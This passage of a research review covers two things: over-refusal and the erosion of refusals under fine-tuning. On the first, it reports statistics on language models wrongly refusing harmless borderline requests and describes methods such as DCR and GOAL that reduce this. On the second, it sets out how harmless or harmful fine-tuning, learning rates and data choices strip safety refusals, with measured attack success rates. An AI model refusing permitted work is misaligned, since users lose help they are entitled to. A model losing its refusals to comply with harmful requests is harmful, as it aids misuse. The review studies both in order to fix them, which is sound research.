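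The choice of prompts probably raised the score too. The harmful and borderline prompts both came from XSTest, where many of the harmful prompts are small edits of the borderline ones. We expect prompts with nearly identical wording to have similar gradients in almost any model. The 1,000 harmful training prompts came from a different collection, HH-RLHF, and the kernel measurements don't show how strongly those were coupled to the borderline prompts.

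### How a refusal lesson changes the margin

Chen and colleagues use a measure that keeps the sign. They start from the whole-reply refusal margin for a borderline request. The training loss for a reply is minus its log-probability, so this margin is the loss for a helpful answer $a$ minus the loss for a refusal $r$:

$$m = L_a - L_r.$$

If $g_r$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of those losses, the gradient of the margin is $g_a - g_r$. A step on harmful requests with refusals as targets changes the weights by $-\eta\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient for those requests. The margin therefore changes by

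$$\Delta m = -\eta\,(g_a - g_r)\cdot\bar g + O(\eta^2) = \eta\,(g_r - g_a)\cdot\bar g + O(\eta^2).$$

The margin rises if $\bar g$ has a larger dot product with $g_r$, the gradient for refusing the borderline request, than with $g_a$, the gradient for answering it. This can happen even when the step makes both replies more likely. For example, if $g_r \cdot \bar g = 0.5$ and $g_a \cdot \bar g = 0.1$, both losses fall, but the loss on the refusal falls more.

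This measure is closely related to the coupling kernel. For the first token, $g_r \cdot \bar g$ is the average of

$$G(x',r)^\top K(x',x)\, G(x,r)$$

over the harmful requests $x$. The two prediction gaps pick out the part of the kernel that affects refusal and preserve its sign.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the formula predicted a rise in the margin for at least 70% of the borderline prompts at every checkpoint. The formula ranks individual requests poorly, so it is more useful as evidence that refusals tend to spread than as a way to predict which requests the model will start refusing.

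A more direct test is to weaken the training on harmful requests and see whether over-refusal falls. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the harmful examples at full weight and then at half weight. Halving the weight raised the average share of borderline prompts answered from 85.5% to 87.5%. It also lowered the share of safe replies on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, from 96% to 86%. This supports coupling, since only the weight on the harmful examples changed. But the effect on over-refusal was small, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that coupling is the only cause.

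All the models in these tests had already been through safety training, so the results show the effects of additional training. Lu and colleagues experimented on base models, which is closer to how a model first learns to refuse.

### Why a few refusals can have a large effect

Refusals made up less than 5% of Lu and colleagues' training data. They could still have a large effect because their gradients tend to point in similar directions and so add up, while gradients from unrelated examples partly cancel.

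Suppose every gradient has length 1. If 1,000 refusal gradients point in the same direction, their sum has length 1,000. If 20,000 ordinary gradients point in independent random directions, their sum has a typical length of only $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$. Real gradients fall between these extremes, but the example shows how a small share of the data can dominate the direction of training.

To measure the alignment, Chen and colleagues stacked the gradients of 200 examples into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their squared length. If a few directions account for nearly all of it, the gradients are approximately low-rank. The table shows the share of squared length in the top ten directions for Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after subtracting each group's average gradient.

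| Training examples | Top ten directions | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts with the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts with helpful replies | 29% | 24% |

Pairing ordinary prompts with the refusals raises the share from 29% to 57%, so the refusals' repetitive wording explains much of the concentration. The further rise to 78% with the harmful prompts must come from the prompts themselves or from how they combine with the refusals. One possible reason is that harmful test prompts resemble each other more than everyday instructions do. Another is that the refusals were written for the harmful prompts but assigned to the ordinary ones at random.

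Chen and colleagues call the space spanned by the top ten directions the refusal subspace, and argue that it accounts for most of the pull on borderline requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this subspace holds 82% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient. But for a typical borderline prompt, its contribution to the predicted change in the margin was only 1.16 times that of all other directions combined. The pull on borderline requests is therefore less concentrated in the subspace than the average harmful gradient is.

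### Do the representations overlap?

Coupling should be stronger if the model represents harmful and borderline requests similarly. Chen and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B-Chat's representations in two dimensions using PCA and found that the two groups were separate at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. To check this pattern in all the dimensions, they trained linear classifiers on 200 prompts of each kind.

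On held-out prompts, the classifiers' AUROC rose from 0.612 at layer 1 to 0.858 at layer 13, then fell to 0.678 at layer 29. So the growing overlap is not just an artifact of the plots, although later layers still carry some information about the difference. Layer 13 is also where Dabas and colleagues' training worked in the same model.

Lu and colleagues used k-means clustering, which groups points without using their labels. At every layer, the clusters matched the harmful and borderline labels for less than 76% of the XSTest prompts. This is weaker evidence of overlap because k-means finds compact groups of any kind, so it could group prompts by topic even if the model clearly represented which ones were harmful.

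### Separating the requests before safety training

One remedy is to add borderline requests with helpful replies to the training data. Coupling limits how well this can work because it runs in both directions ($K(x,x')$ is the transpose of $K(x',x)$). If training a model to refuse a harmful request makes it more likely to refuse a borderline one, training it to answer the borderline request can make it more likely to answer the harmful one.

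Lu and colleagues instead try to weaken the coupling before ordinary safety training begins. Their method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), trains the model to represent prompts of the same kind similarly and to represent harmful prompts differently from borderline ones. It applies this contrastive loss at layer 13 or 15, depending on the model, and freezes the later layers. This stage uses 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, and takes less than a minute.

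The table compares DCR to safety training alone and to safety training that includes the XSTest prompts and helpful replies. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply.

| Model and training | XSTest answered | Four other borderline sets answered | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety training | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| With helpful replies added | 75% | 78% | 77% |
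| With DCR first | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training | 66% | 72% | 95% |
| With helpful replies added | 74% | 78% | 95% |
| With DCR first | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety training | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| With helpful replies added | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| With DCR first | 93% | 92% | 91% |

The XSTest results are inflated because Lu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 borderline prompts. On the other four sets, which are a better test, DCR raised the average share of prompts answered by 10 to 16 percentage points over safety training alone. Safety improved in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two. DCR also somewhat reduced general ability. For example, Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%.

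After DCR, the measured coupling between harmful and borderline prompts was much lower. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the representations must reduce the coupling, but their proof contains an error. They assume that the product of two vectors' lengths is no larger than their dot product, but that product is never smaller than the dot product. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the product of the lengths is 1 and the dot product is 0. The claim that DCR works by reducing coupling therefore depends on the measurements.

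### Removing refusal directions from the gradients

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, changes the gradients during fine-tuning. The training data consists of 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful replies, and 100 borderline prompts, also with helpful replies. For each borderline example, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$\tilde g_a = g_a - P g_a,$$

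where $P$ projects onto the subspace. It leaves the harmful gradients alone, so the pull they exert on borderline requests remains. The method helps in a less obvious way. Within the subspace, a step towards the helpful answer can make the refusal more likely too, and by a larger amount. Removing that part lowers the refusal margin, compared with an ordinary step, if

$$P g_r \cdot P g_a > \|P g_a\|^2.$$

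In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this held for about 70% of borderline prompts. For the rest, the projection removes part of the gradient that would have lowered the margin.

GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, similar to the one in DCR, at the final layer. The next table shows what each part contributes in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The borderline column is an average over five test sets, and the last column combines four sets of harmful prompts.

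| Training | Borderline answered | Safe on JailbreakBench | Safe on four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Projection only | 87.4% | 95% | 98.1% |
| Contrastive loss only | 86.3% | 96% | 98.5% |
| Both (GOAL) | 90.9% | 96% | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning, whose data includes the 100 borderline prompts with helpful replies. The projection adds 1.9 percentage points, about as much as halving the weight on harmful examples, but it damages safety far less. Combining the two adds 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues tested on different prompts from those they trained on, and none of the training prompts came from two of the five test sets.

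In a blind comparison of 200 replies from each method, human judges found unwarranted refusals in 10% of GOAL's replies and 21.5% of those from ordinary fine-tuning. They also rated GOAL's replies more helpful and more correct.

In one control experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated the projection with ten random directions, and the share of borderline prompts answered fell from 85.5% to 81.1%. This is hard to explain because the model has over a million trainable weights in this set-up, so ten random directions should contain only about a hundred-thousandth of a gradient's squared length, and removing them should make almost no difference. The 4.4-point fall is also much larger than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning, which had a standard deviation below one point on each test set. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, which makes it harder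 to attribute the 1.9-point gain to the refusal subspace.

Chen and colleagues also tested DCR on borderline prompts from three collections. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered slightly more of these with DCR than with ordinary fine-tuning (86.3% against 85.5%), but Llama-2-13B-Chat answered fewer (81.4% against 84.0%). This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' results, because both models had already had safety training, and DCR is meant to come before it.

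Qwen3-8B, a more recent model, had less over-refusal to correct. It answered 92.7% of the borderline prompts before any extra training, and GOAL raised this to 95.3%.

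## How much does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model to answer harmless requests can make it more willing to answer harmful ones. This can happen through the same coupling that spreads refusals to harmless requests. Some later studies find almost no loss of refusals, while others find that most refusals disappear. Differences in training settings explain much of this disagreement.

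### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The versions were the developer's original, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Both kinds of extra training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the HEx-PHI requests to 0%. They then trained each version on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with five passes through the data, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the replies to HEx-PHI.

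They compared full-weight training with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM changes all the weights, but it computes each update at a nearby point in weight space where the loss is higher. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The table shows the ASR for Alpaca, averaged over two runs.

| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
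|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 52.1% |
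| Qwen2.5, 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

Full-weight training on 100 examples removed most of the refusals in every version, with only 25 updates at a batch size of 20. Training on Dolly had a similar effect, with attack success rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. In a version of Llama-3.1 that had learned to refuse through preference tuning instead of imitation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0%.

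With 100 examples, LoRA protected refusals well and even slightly lowered the ASR for both original models. With 5,000 examples, it protected them much less, especially in Llama-3.1. ASAM protected refusals less well than LoRA in all six versions. It did best in the two Qwen2.5 versions with extra safety training, where the ASR after 100 examples stayed below 25%. The methods also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the original weights or of seeking flat regions.

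An ASR of 0% was a poor guide to how well refusals would last, since the ASR measures which side of the boundary each request is on but not how far it is from the boundary. The versions with 256 extra safety examples started with lower ASRs than the original models but had higher ones after full-weight training on 100 examples. With LoRA, the ASR of the Llama-3.1 version was ten times that of the original.

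Whether harmless fine-tuning leaves a model worse than the original also depends on the test. On the StrongREJECT requests, the ASR was 55.2% for the developer's original model, 9.5% after the larger dose of safety training and 53.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The harmless fine-tuning therefore undid the extra safety training but left the model no worse than the original. On HEx-PHI, the corresponding figures for Llama-3.1 are 6.2%, 0% and 59.6%, so the model ended up far worse than the original.

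### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning weakened the model's general ability as well as its refusals. MMLU is a four-choice exam on subjects from law to physics, on which guessing scores about 25%. Full-weight training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the original Llama-3.1's score from 68.6% to 55.0%, erasing nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing. A developer who checked the model's general ability would probably not release it.

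Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are more fragile than knowledge, and other runs support this better than the full-weight Llama-3.1 runs do. In the original Qwen2.5, fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the MMLU score only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while the ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The difference is clearer in Llama-3.1 with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, its ASR had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, but it had lost only about 3 points on MMLU, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the weakened refusals.

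### Learning rate and batch size

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the weakening of refusals. They trained all the weights of several chat models on Dolly, varying the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. Lower learning rates and larger batches make the weights change more smoothly and usually by less.

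For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best combination of settings cut the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. For fine-tuning on Alpaca, better settings cut the ASR from 18.5% to 8.1%, though the MT-Bench score fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Even with an ASR of 4.6%, the model probably refuses less often than it did before fine-tuning, since Dabas and colleagues found that the original model refused 99.6% of AdvBench requests.

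The next table compares the initial settings with the best ones for three models trained on Dolly. The jailbreak columns show results on harmful requests worded to get past refusals. The last two columns show scores on harmless prompts from the same collection, with higher scores being better.

| Model | AdvBench ASR, initial | Best | Jailbreak ASR, initial | Best | Harmless prompts, initial | Best |
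|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

Better settings helped in every model, but they lowered scores on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones, rather than getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

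The settings may matter so much because they affect how far training moves the weights. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate tended to be higher the further the weights had moved from their original values. They also added random noise to the weights, with no training. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while general ability was still declining slowly. Noise has no content, so this suggests refusals can fail simply because the weights have moved too far.

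The full-weight runs by Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At that rate, Kim and colleagues found that the ASR rose early and stayed high however many passes they made through the data. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, more passes lowered it from 15.6% to 8.6%. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of selected harmless examples, also found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The ASR of 75.4% after 100 examples therefore comes from fairly aggressive training, and the drop in MMLU is consistent with this.

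Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven specific tasks at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy on the task, but it also raised the ASR much more in all three models on most tasks. A developer who chose the learning rate by task accuracy alone would therefore often pick the one that weakens refusals more. The ASR of Mistral-7B-Instruct, already 65.5% before fine-tuning, rose substantially even at the lower rate.

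### Choosing the checkpoint by task accuracy

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested four models trained with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, using the checkpoint with the best accuracy on each task. The models received 1,840 harmful requests, and the Llama Guard classifier judged their replies.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful replies was 5.1% before fine-tuning. It was 6.9% after training on school maths problems, 3.6% after science questions with worked answers, 6.5% after multiple-choice science questions, and 7.8% after yes/no questions about a passage. Qwen3-4B became safer after training on three of the four tasks, including the maths problems, which lowered its rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. The rates generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and fell later, while task accuracy kept improving. The researchers don't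 know why refusals recovered.

The exception was multiple-choice training, which raised the rate for Qwen3-4B to 48.7%. Some models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no such help. These labels resulted from damage to the models' ability to write replies rather than a loss of safety.

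The choice of test requests could also reverse the conclusion. After training on the maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests selected for clearly harmful intent. Asif and Amiri also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on the same maths problems, but report a substantial loss of safety. The choice of test requests may partly explain this difference.

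These results are hard to reconcile with an ASR of 44.8% for LoRA on Alpaca, even allowing for the different tests and judges. The type of data could matter, since Alpaca covers many kinds of everyday requests rather than just maths problems. But the studies also differ in learning rate, rank and number of updates, and nobody appears to have varied these one at a time across all the datasets.

### Other training objectives

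Most of these studies train a model to imitate target replies. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with five other training objectives, using the same data and LoRA settings for each. They measured the attack success rate on harmful requests, most of them wrapped in jailbreak prompts, so their results aren't comparable with the rates above.

With up to 50,000 tokens of training data, the ASR was similar for all six objectives. With 200,000 or more, differences appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR rose most with imitation and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning. It was lowest with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation with a preference term:

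$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda \log \sigma\bigl(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\lambda$ the weight of the preference term. After 800,000 tokens of maths problems, the ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. With this method, the ASR was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

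ORPO's advantage may come from its data as much as from its formula. Some of the rejected replies were unsafe, so ORPO included a form of safety training that imitation did not. But DPO used the same kind of pairs and its ASR still rose about as steeply as imitation's, so unsafe rejected replies are not enough on their own to prevent this rise.

The differences are also small when averaged over all amounts of training. On the maths problems, the average ASR was 6.8% for ORPO and 8.5% for imitation, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. On the three other datasets, the six objectives were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. The highest average on the maths problems, 11.5%, came from an objective meant to penalise the model for drifting from its original output probabilities. The published formula subtracts this penalty from the loss, which would reward drift, but this may be a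 misprint.

The differences are larger with reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's rate of unsafe answers was 39.0%. The rate was 10.3% after training on following instructions, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks. These results show that training without a safety objective can move the boundary a long way in either direction, but they don't measure how fast refusals erode, because the models had no earlier safety training to lose.

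### Do a few examples do most of the damage?

Harmless data might weaken refusals because a few unusual examples work against the model's safety training. He, Xia and Henderson presented evidence for this in *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?* (2024), and Guan and colleagues developed the idea further. It is easiest to state with gradients. Let $L_s$ be the loss for refusing a set of harmful requests and $g_s$ its gradient. A training step of size $\eta$ on harmless example $i$, whose gradient is $g_i$, changes that loss by

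$$\Delta L_s = -\eta\, g_s \cdot g_i + O(\eta^2).$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on refusals goes up. This is called gradient conflict. If it were the main reason refusals weaken, fine-tuning on a dataset without the conflicting examples should leave them mostly intact.

Guo and colleagues tested this prediction. They ranked Alpaca examples by conflict, using a method from each of the two earlier studies, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 lowest-conflict examples. The table compares the attack success rates with those after training on 100 random examples.

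| Extra safety training | Random | Least conflict, 2024 method | Least conflict, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points, and more damage in the sixth. Some of these differences may be noise, since the attack success rates for random examples differ by up to 4 points from those in the main experiment, which used the same settings.

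The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 52% in every case, so the conflicting examples can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. Their results support this, but their description of the damage from low-conflict and random examples as comparable is too strong. For the original model, the 2024 method prevented about a third of the rise in ASR.

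The mathematics suggests how refusals could weaken without conflict. A model that already refuses firmly has a prediction gap near zero, so $g_s$ is small and the first term of the formula contributes little. The next term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_s$. Near a minimum of $L_s$, this term can't be negative, and for a given direction it grows with the square of the distance moved. Any large enough movement could then weaken refusals, unless it happened to avoid all the directions that matter to them. This would also help to explain the effect of the learning rate. If so, the choice of examples might matter more in gentler training, where the weights move less, but the experiment used only the aggressive settings.

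### Which features of a dataset matter?

Whole datasets can differ far more in their effect on refusals than these subsets of Alpaca. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca. After training on Orca, a set of detailed explanations generated with GPT-4, its ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. The Orca-trained models scored about as well as the Alpaca-trained model on MT-Bench or slightly better, so a failure to learn doesn't explain their low ASR.

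Kim and colleagues found that Orca resembled a safety-training dataset more than Alpaca or Dolly did. But its similarity score was only 0.013, where 1 would mean identical structure, so they doubt that similarity explains the result. According to a summary of other research in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data can instead make a model lose its safety training. A simpler possibility is that some of the Orca replies are themselves refusals or cautious answers, since GPT-4 wrote them.

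Pandey, Simko and colleagues, in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for measurable features that predict how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmless datasets (Alpaca, engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two harmful ones, then attacked each model with three automated methods that search for prompts to get past its refusals. The average attack success rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning, between 20.0% and 21.7% after the harmless datasets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful ones.

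The effect of the harmless data is too small to support strong conclusions. All the reported rates are consistent with a test set of 80 requests. If so, the largest increase with harmless data was seven more successes in 240 attempts.

Across the six datasets, the attack success rate was higher when replies were longer, prompts and replies were more toxic, and replies used a less varied vocabulary. The correlation with reply length was 0.71, with a reported p-value below 0.001. That p-value matches a sample of 18, which counts the three attacks on each model as separate datasets. With six independent datasets, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.11. The harmful datasets probably account for the link with toxicity. Longer texts also repeat more words, so length and vocabulary may measure the same feature. These results can suggest larger experiments, but they can't show which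 harmless data is risky.

Whether the model refused the training requests before fine-tuning may be a better predictor of how much its refusals weaken than the text of the requests alone. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. Ordinary Alpaca examples, which the model seldom refuses, had little effect in their experiments. After training on 1,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 for harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help.

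Methods for reducing over-refusal train models to answer the kind of harmless request they used to refuse, which is a good reason to keep refusals of harmful requests in the training data.

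## Does fine-tuning erase the recognition of harm or change what follows from it?

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. Most of the evidence suggests that recognition survives, which leaves two explanations for the loss of refusals. In the drift account, training moves the representations of harmful requests out of the region that leads to refusal. In the readout account, the representations stay where they were, but training changes the readout, the later computation that uses them to choose the first words of the response.

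Suppose one layer of a model gives each request a harm score, and the later layers refuse any request that scores above 5.

| What fine-tuning changes | Score of harmful requests | Score of harmless requests | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Recognition disappears | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Representations drift | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| Readout changes | 8 | 2 | 9 |

The model answers harmful requests in all of the last three rows, so we can't tell from its behaviour which change took place. We can tell by using two classifiers that take the scores as input, one trained after the fine-tuning and one kept from the original model with its cut-off at 5. The new classifier would fail only if recognition had disappeared, while the original would also fail if the representations had drifted.

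Whether fine-tuning erases the recognition of harm or changes what follows from it depends on which layer is examined. A change to layer 20 affects how the model uses layer 10's representations, but it changes layer 30's representations themselves.

### Harmful requests remain recognisable

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 300 harmful instructions with compliant replies. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful cybersecurity requests in HarmBench. New linear classifiers, trained on the fine-tuned models' representations, still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. This rules out a loss of recognition, but the representation of harm may have drifted. Tian and colleagues also warn that the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism is intact.

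*DataShield* reports a similar result for fine-tuning on harmless data. In Llama-3-8B, the representations of harmful requests barely moved along a harmfulness direction but rose much more along a compliance direction. Because the representations moved, the result fits drift out of the refused region at least as well as it fits a change in the readout.

A model's ability to recognise harm is also weak evidence of safety training, because models have that ability without any. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on three base models, which had never learned to refuse, and on their safety-trained versions. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained ones. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84. Pretraining therefore supplies most of the ability to recognise harm, and fine-tuning could remove everything that safety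 training added while leaving that ability almost intact.

In the same study, the original models' cut-offs failed after harmful fine-tuning, which is some evidence of drift. Accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts fell as low as 33%, which is what a classifier gets by labelling everything harmless. The harmful prompts' scores had apparently fallen below the old cut-off, as in the third row of the table.

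Zhao and colleagues instead found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. The results may differ because the two groups measured harmfulness at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues used the last token of the user's instruction, whereas Lee and colleagues used the last token of the whole prompt, where the refusal signal is. A harm classifier trained at that later position may partly detect refusal, in which case its scores would shift when the model stops refusing.

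### Compliance overtakes refusal in the late layers

Guo and colleagues make the main case for the readout account. They analysed the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, before and after full-weight fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples.

They first used a method called the logit lens, which shows what a model would say if it stopped computing at an intermediate layer. It takes the representation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, at the position where the reply begins, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$:

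$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}(h_\ell).$$

The first-token refusal margin is then calculated from the logits $z_\ell$ as usual. Before fine-tuning, the refusal score for harmful prompts grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety-relevant information survives fine-tuning but no longer controls the output. Their result shows that fine-tuning didn't remove the tendency towards refusal words. The evidence would be stronger with harmless prompts as a control, because if the refusal score rose just as much for a bread recipe, it would have little to do with harm. The logit lens can also give misleading results for early layers, because training doesn't require their representations to be meaningful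 when the output matrix is applied to them directly.

### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues then looked for the part of the network where refusals are most sensitive to changes in the weights. Fisher information measures this sensitivity. For one block of weights, they estimated it from the gradients $g_i$ of the log-probability of the correct reply to each of $N = 100$ prompts:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top \hat F v.$$

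The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$, which is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. The safety measurement used harmful prompts, with refusals as the correct replies. The comparison measurement used a model trained on science questions from the SciQ dataset, with the right answers as the correct replies.

The extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last few. In the final layer's MLP output projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's result back into the representation, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for the science questions.

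Guo and colleagues see this as damage to a narrow pathway that routes harmful requests to refusals. But some of the rise in sharpness may reflect the lost refusals themselves, because the gradients contain the prediction gap, which widens as the model stops refusing. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 99% to 40%, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.6 and its square grows 3,600-fold, even if nothing else changes. The science model still answered most of its questions correctly, so its gap would have grown much less. However, the gap affects the gradients in every layer, so it can't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last ones. That contrast is better evidence for a change near the output than the 11.2-fold rise alone.

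The sharpness measurements also don't explain why refusals were fragile to begin with. Where sharpness is low, a small change to the weights should do little damage to refusals. Refusals failed anyway, so fine-tuning must have moved the weights too far for the original sharpness to predict the damage.

### Swapping activations

To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran both versions of the model on the same harmful prompt, copied the representation at one layer from the safety-trained version into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned version finish the computation. If $m_{\text{tuned}}$ and $m_{\text{safe}}$ are the two versions' ordinary margins and $m_\ell$ is the margin after a swap at layer $\ell$, the effect of the swap is

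$$\frac{m_\ell - m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

A swap at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse swap made the safety-trained version favour compliance. Guo and colleagues take these results to show that the final layer is the main cause.

The swap at the final layer restores 96.9% of the margin, but this is weak evidence about where fine-tuning changed the model. Only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication follow that layer, so the swap transfers a nearly finished answer. Even if fine-tuning had changed only layer 3, the same swap would restore 100% of the margin. The result does show that the last normalisation and the output matrix contribute very little to the loss of refusals.

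Swaps at earlier layers are more informative. If all the damage were in layer 3, every swap from that layer onward would fully restore the margin, whereas if it were all in the final layer, no earlier swap would have any effect. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth and was largest at the end, which suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model kept pushing the margin back towards compliance.

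However, they swapped the representation only at the position where the reply begins. Later layers could still draw, through attention, on the fine-tuned model's own representations of the words in the request. If those representations had drifted, they could undo a swap made at an early layer, even with the later layers undamaged.

### What quick recovery shows

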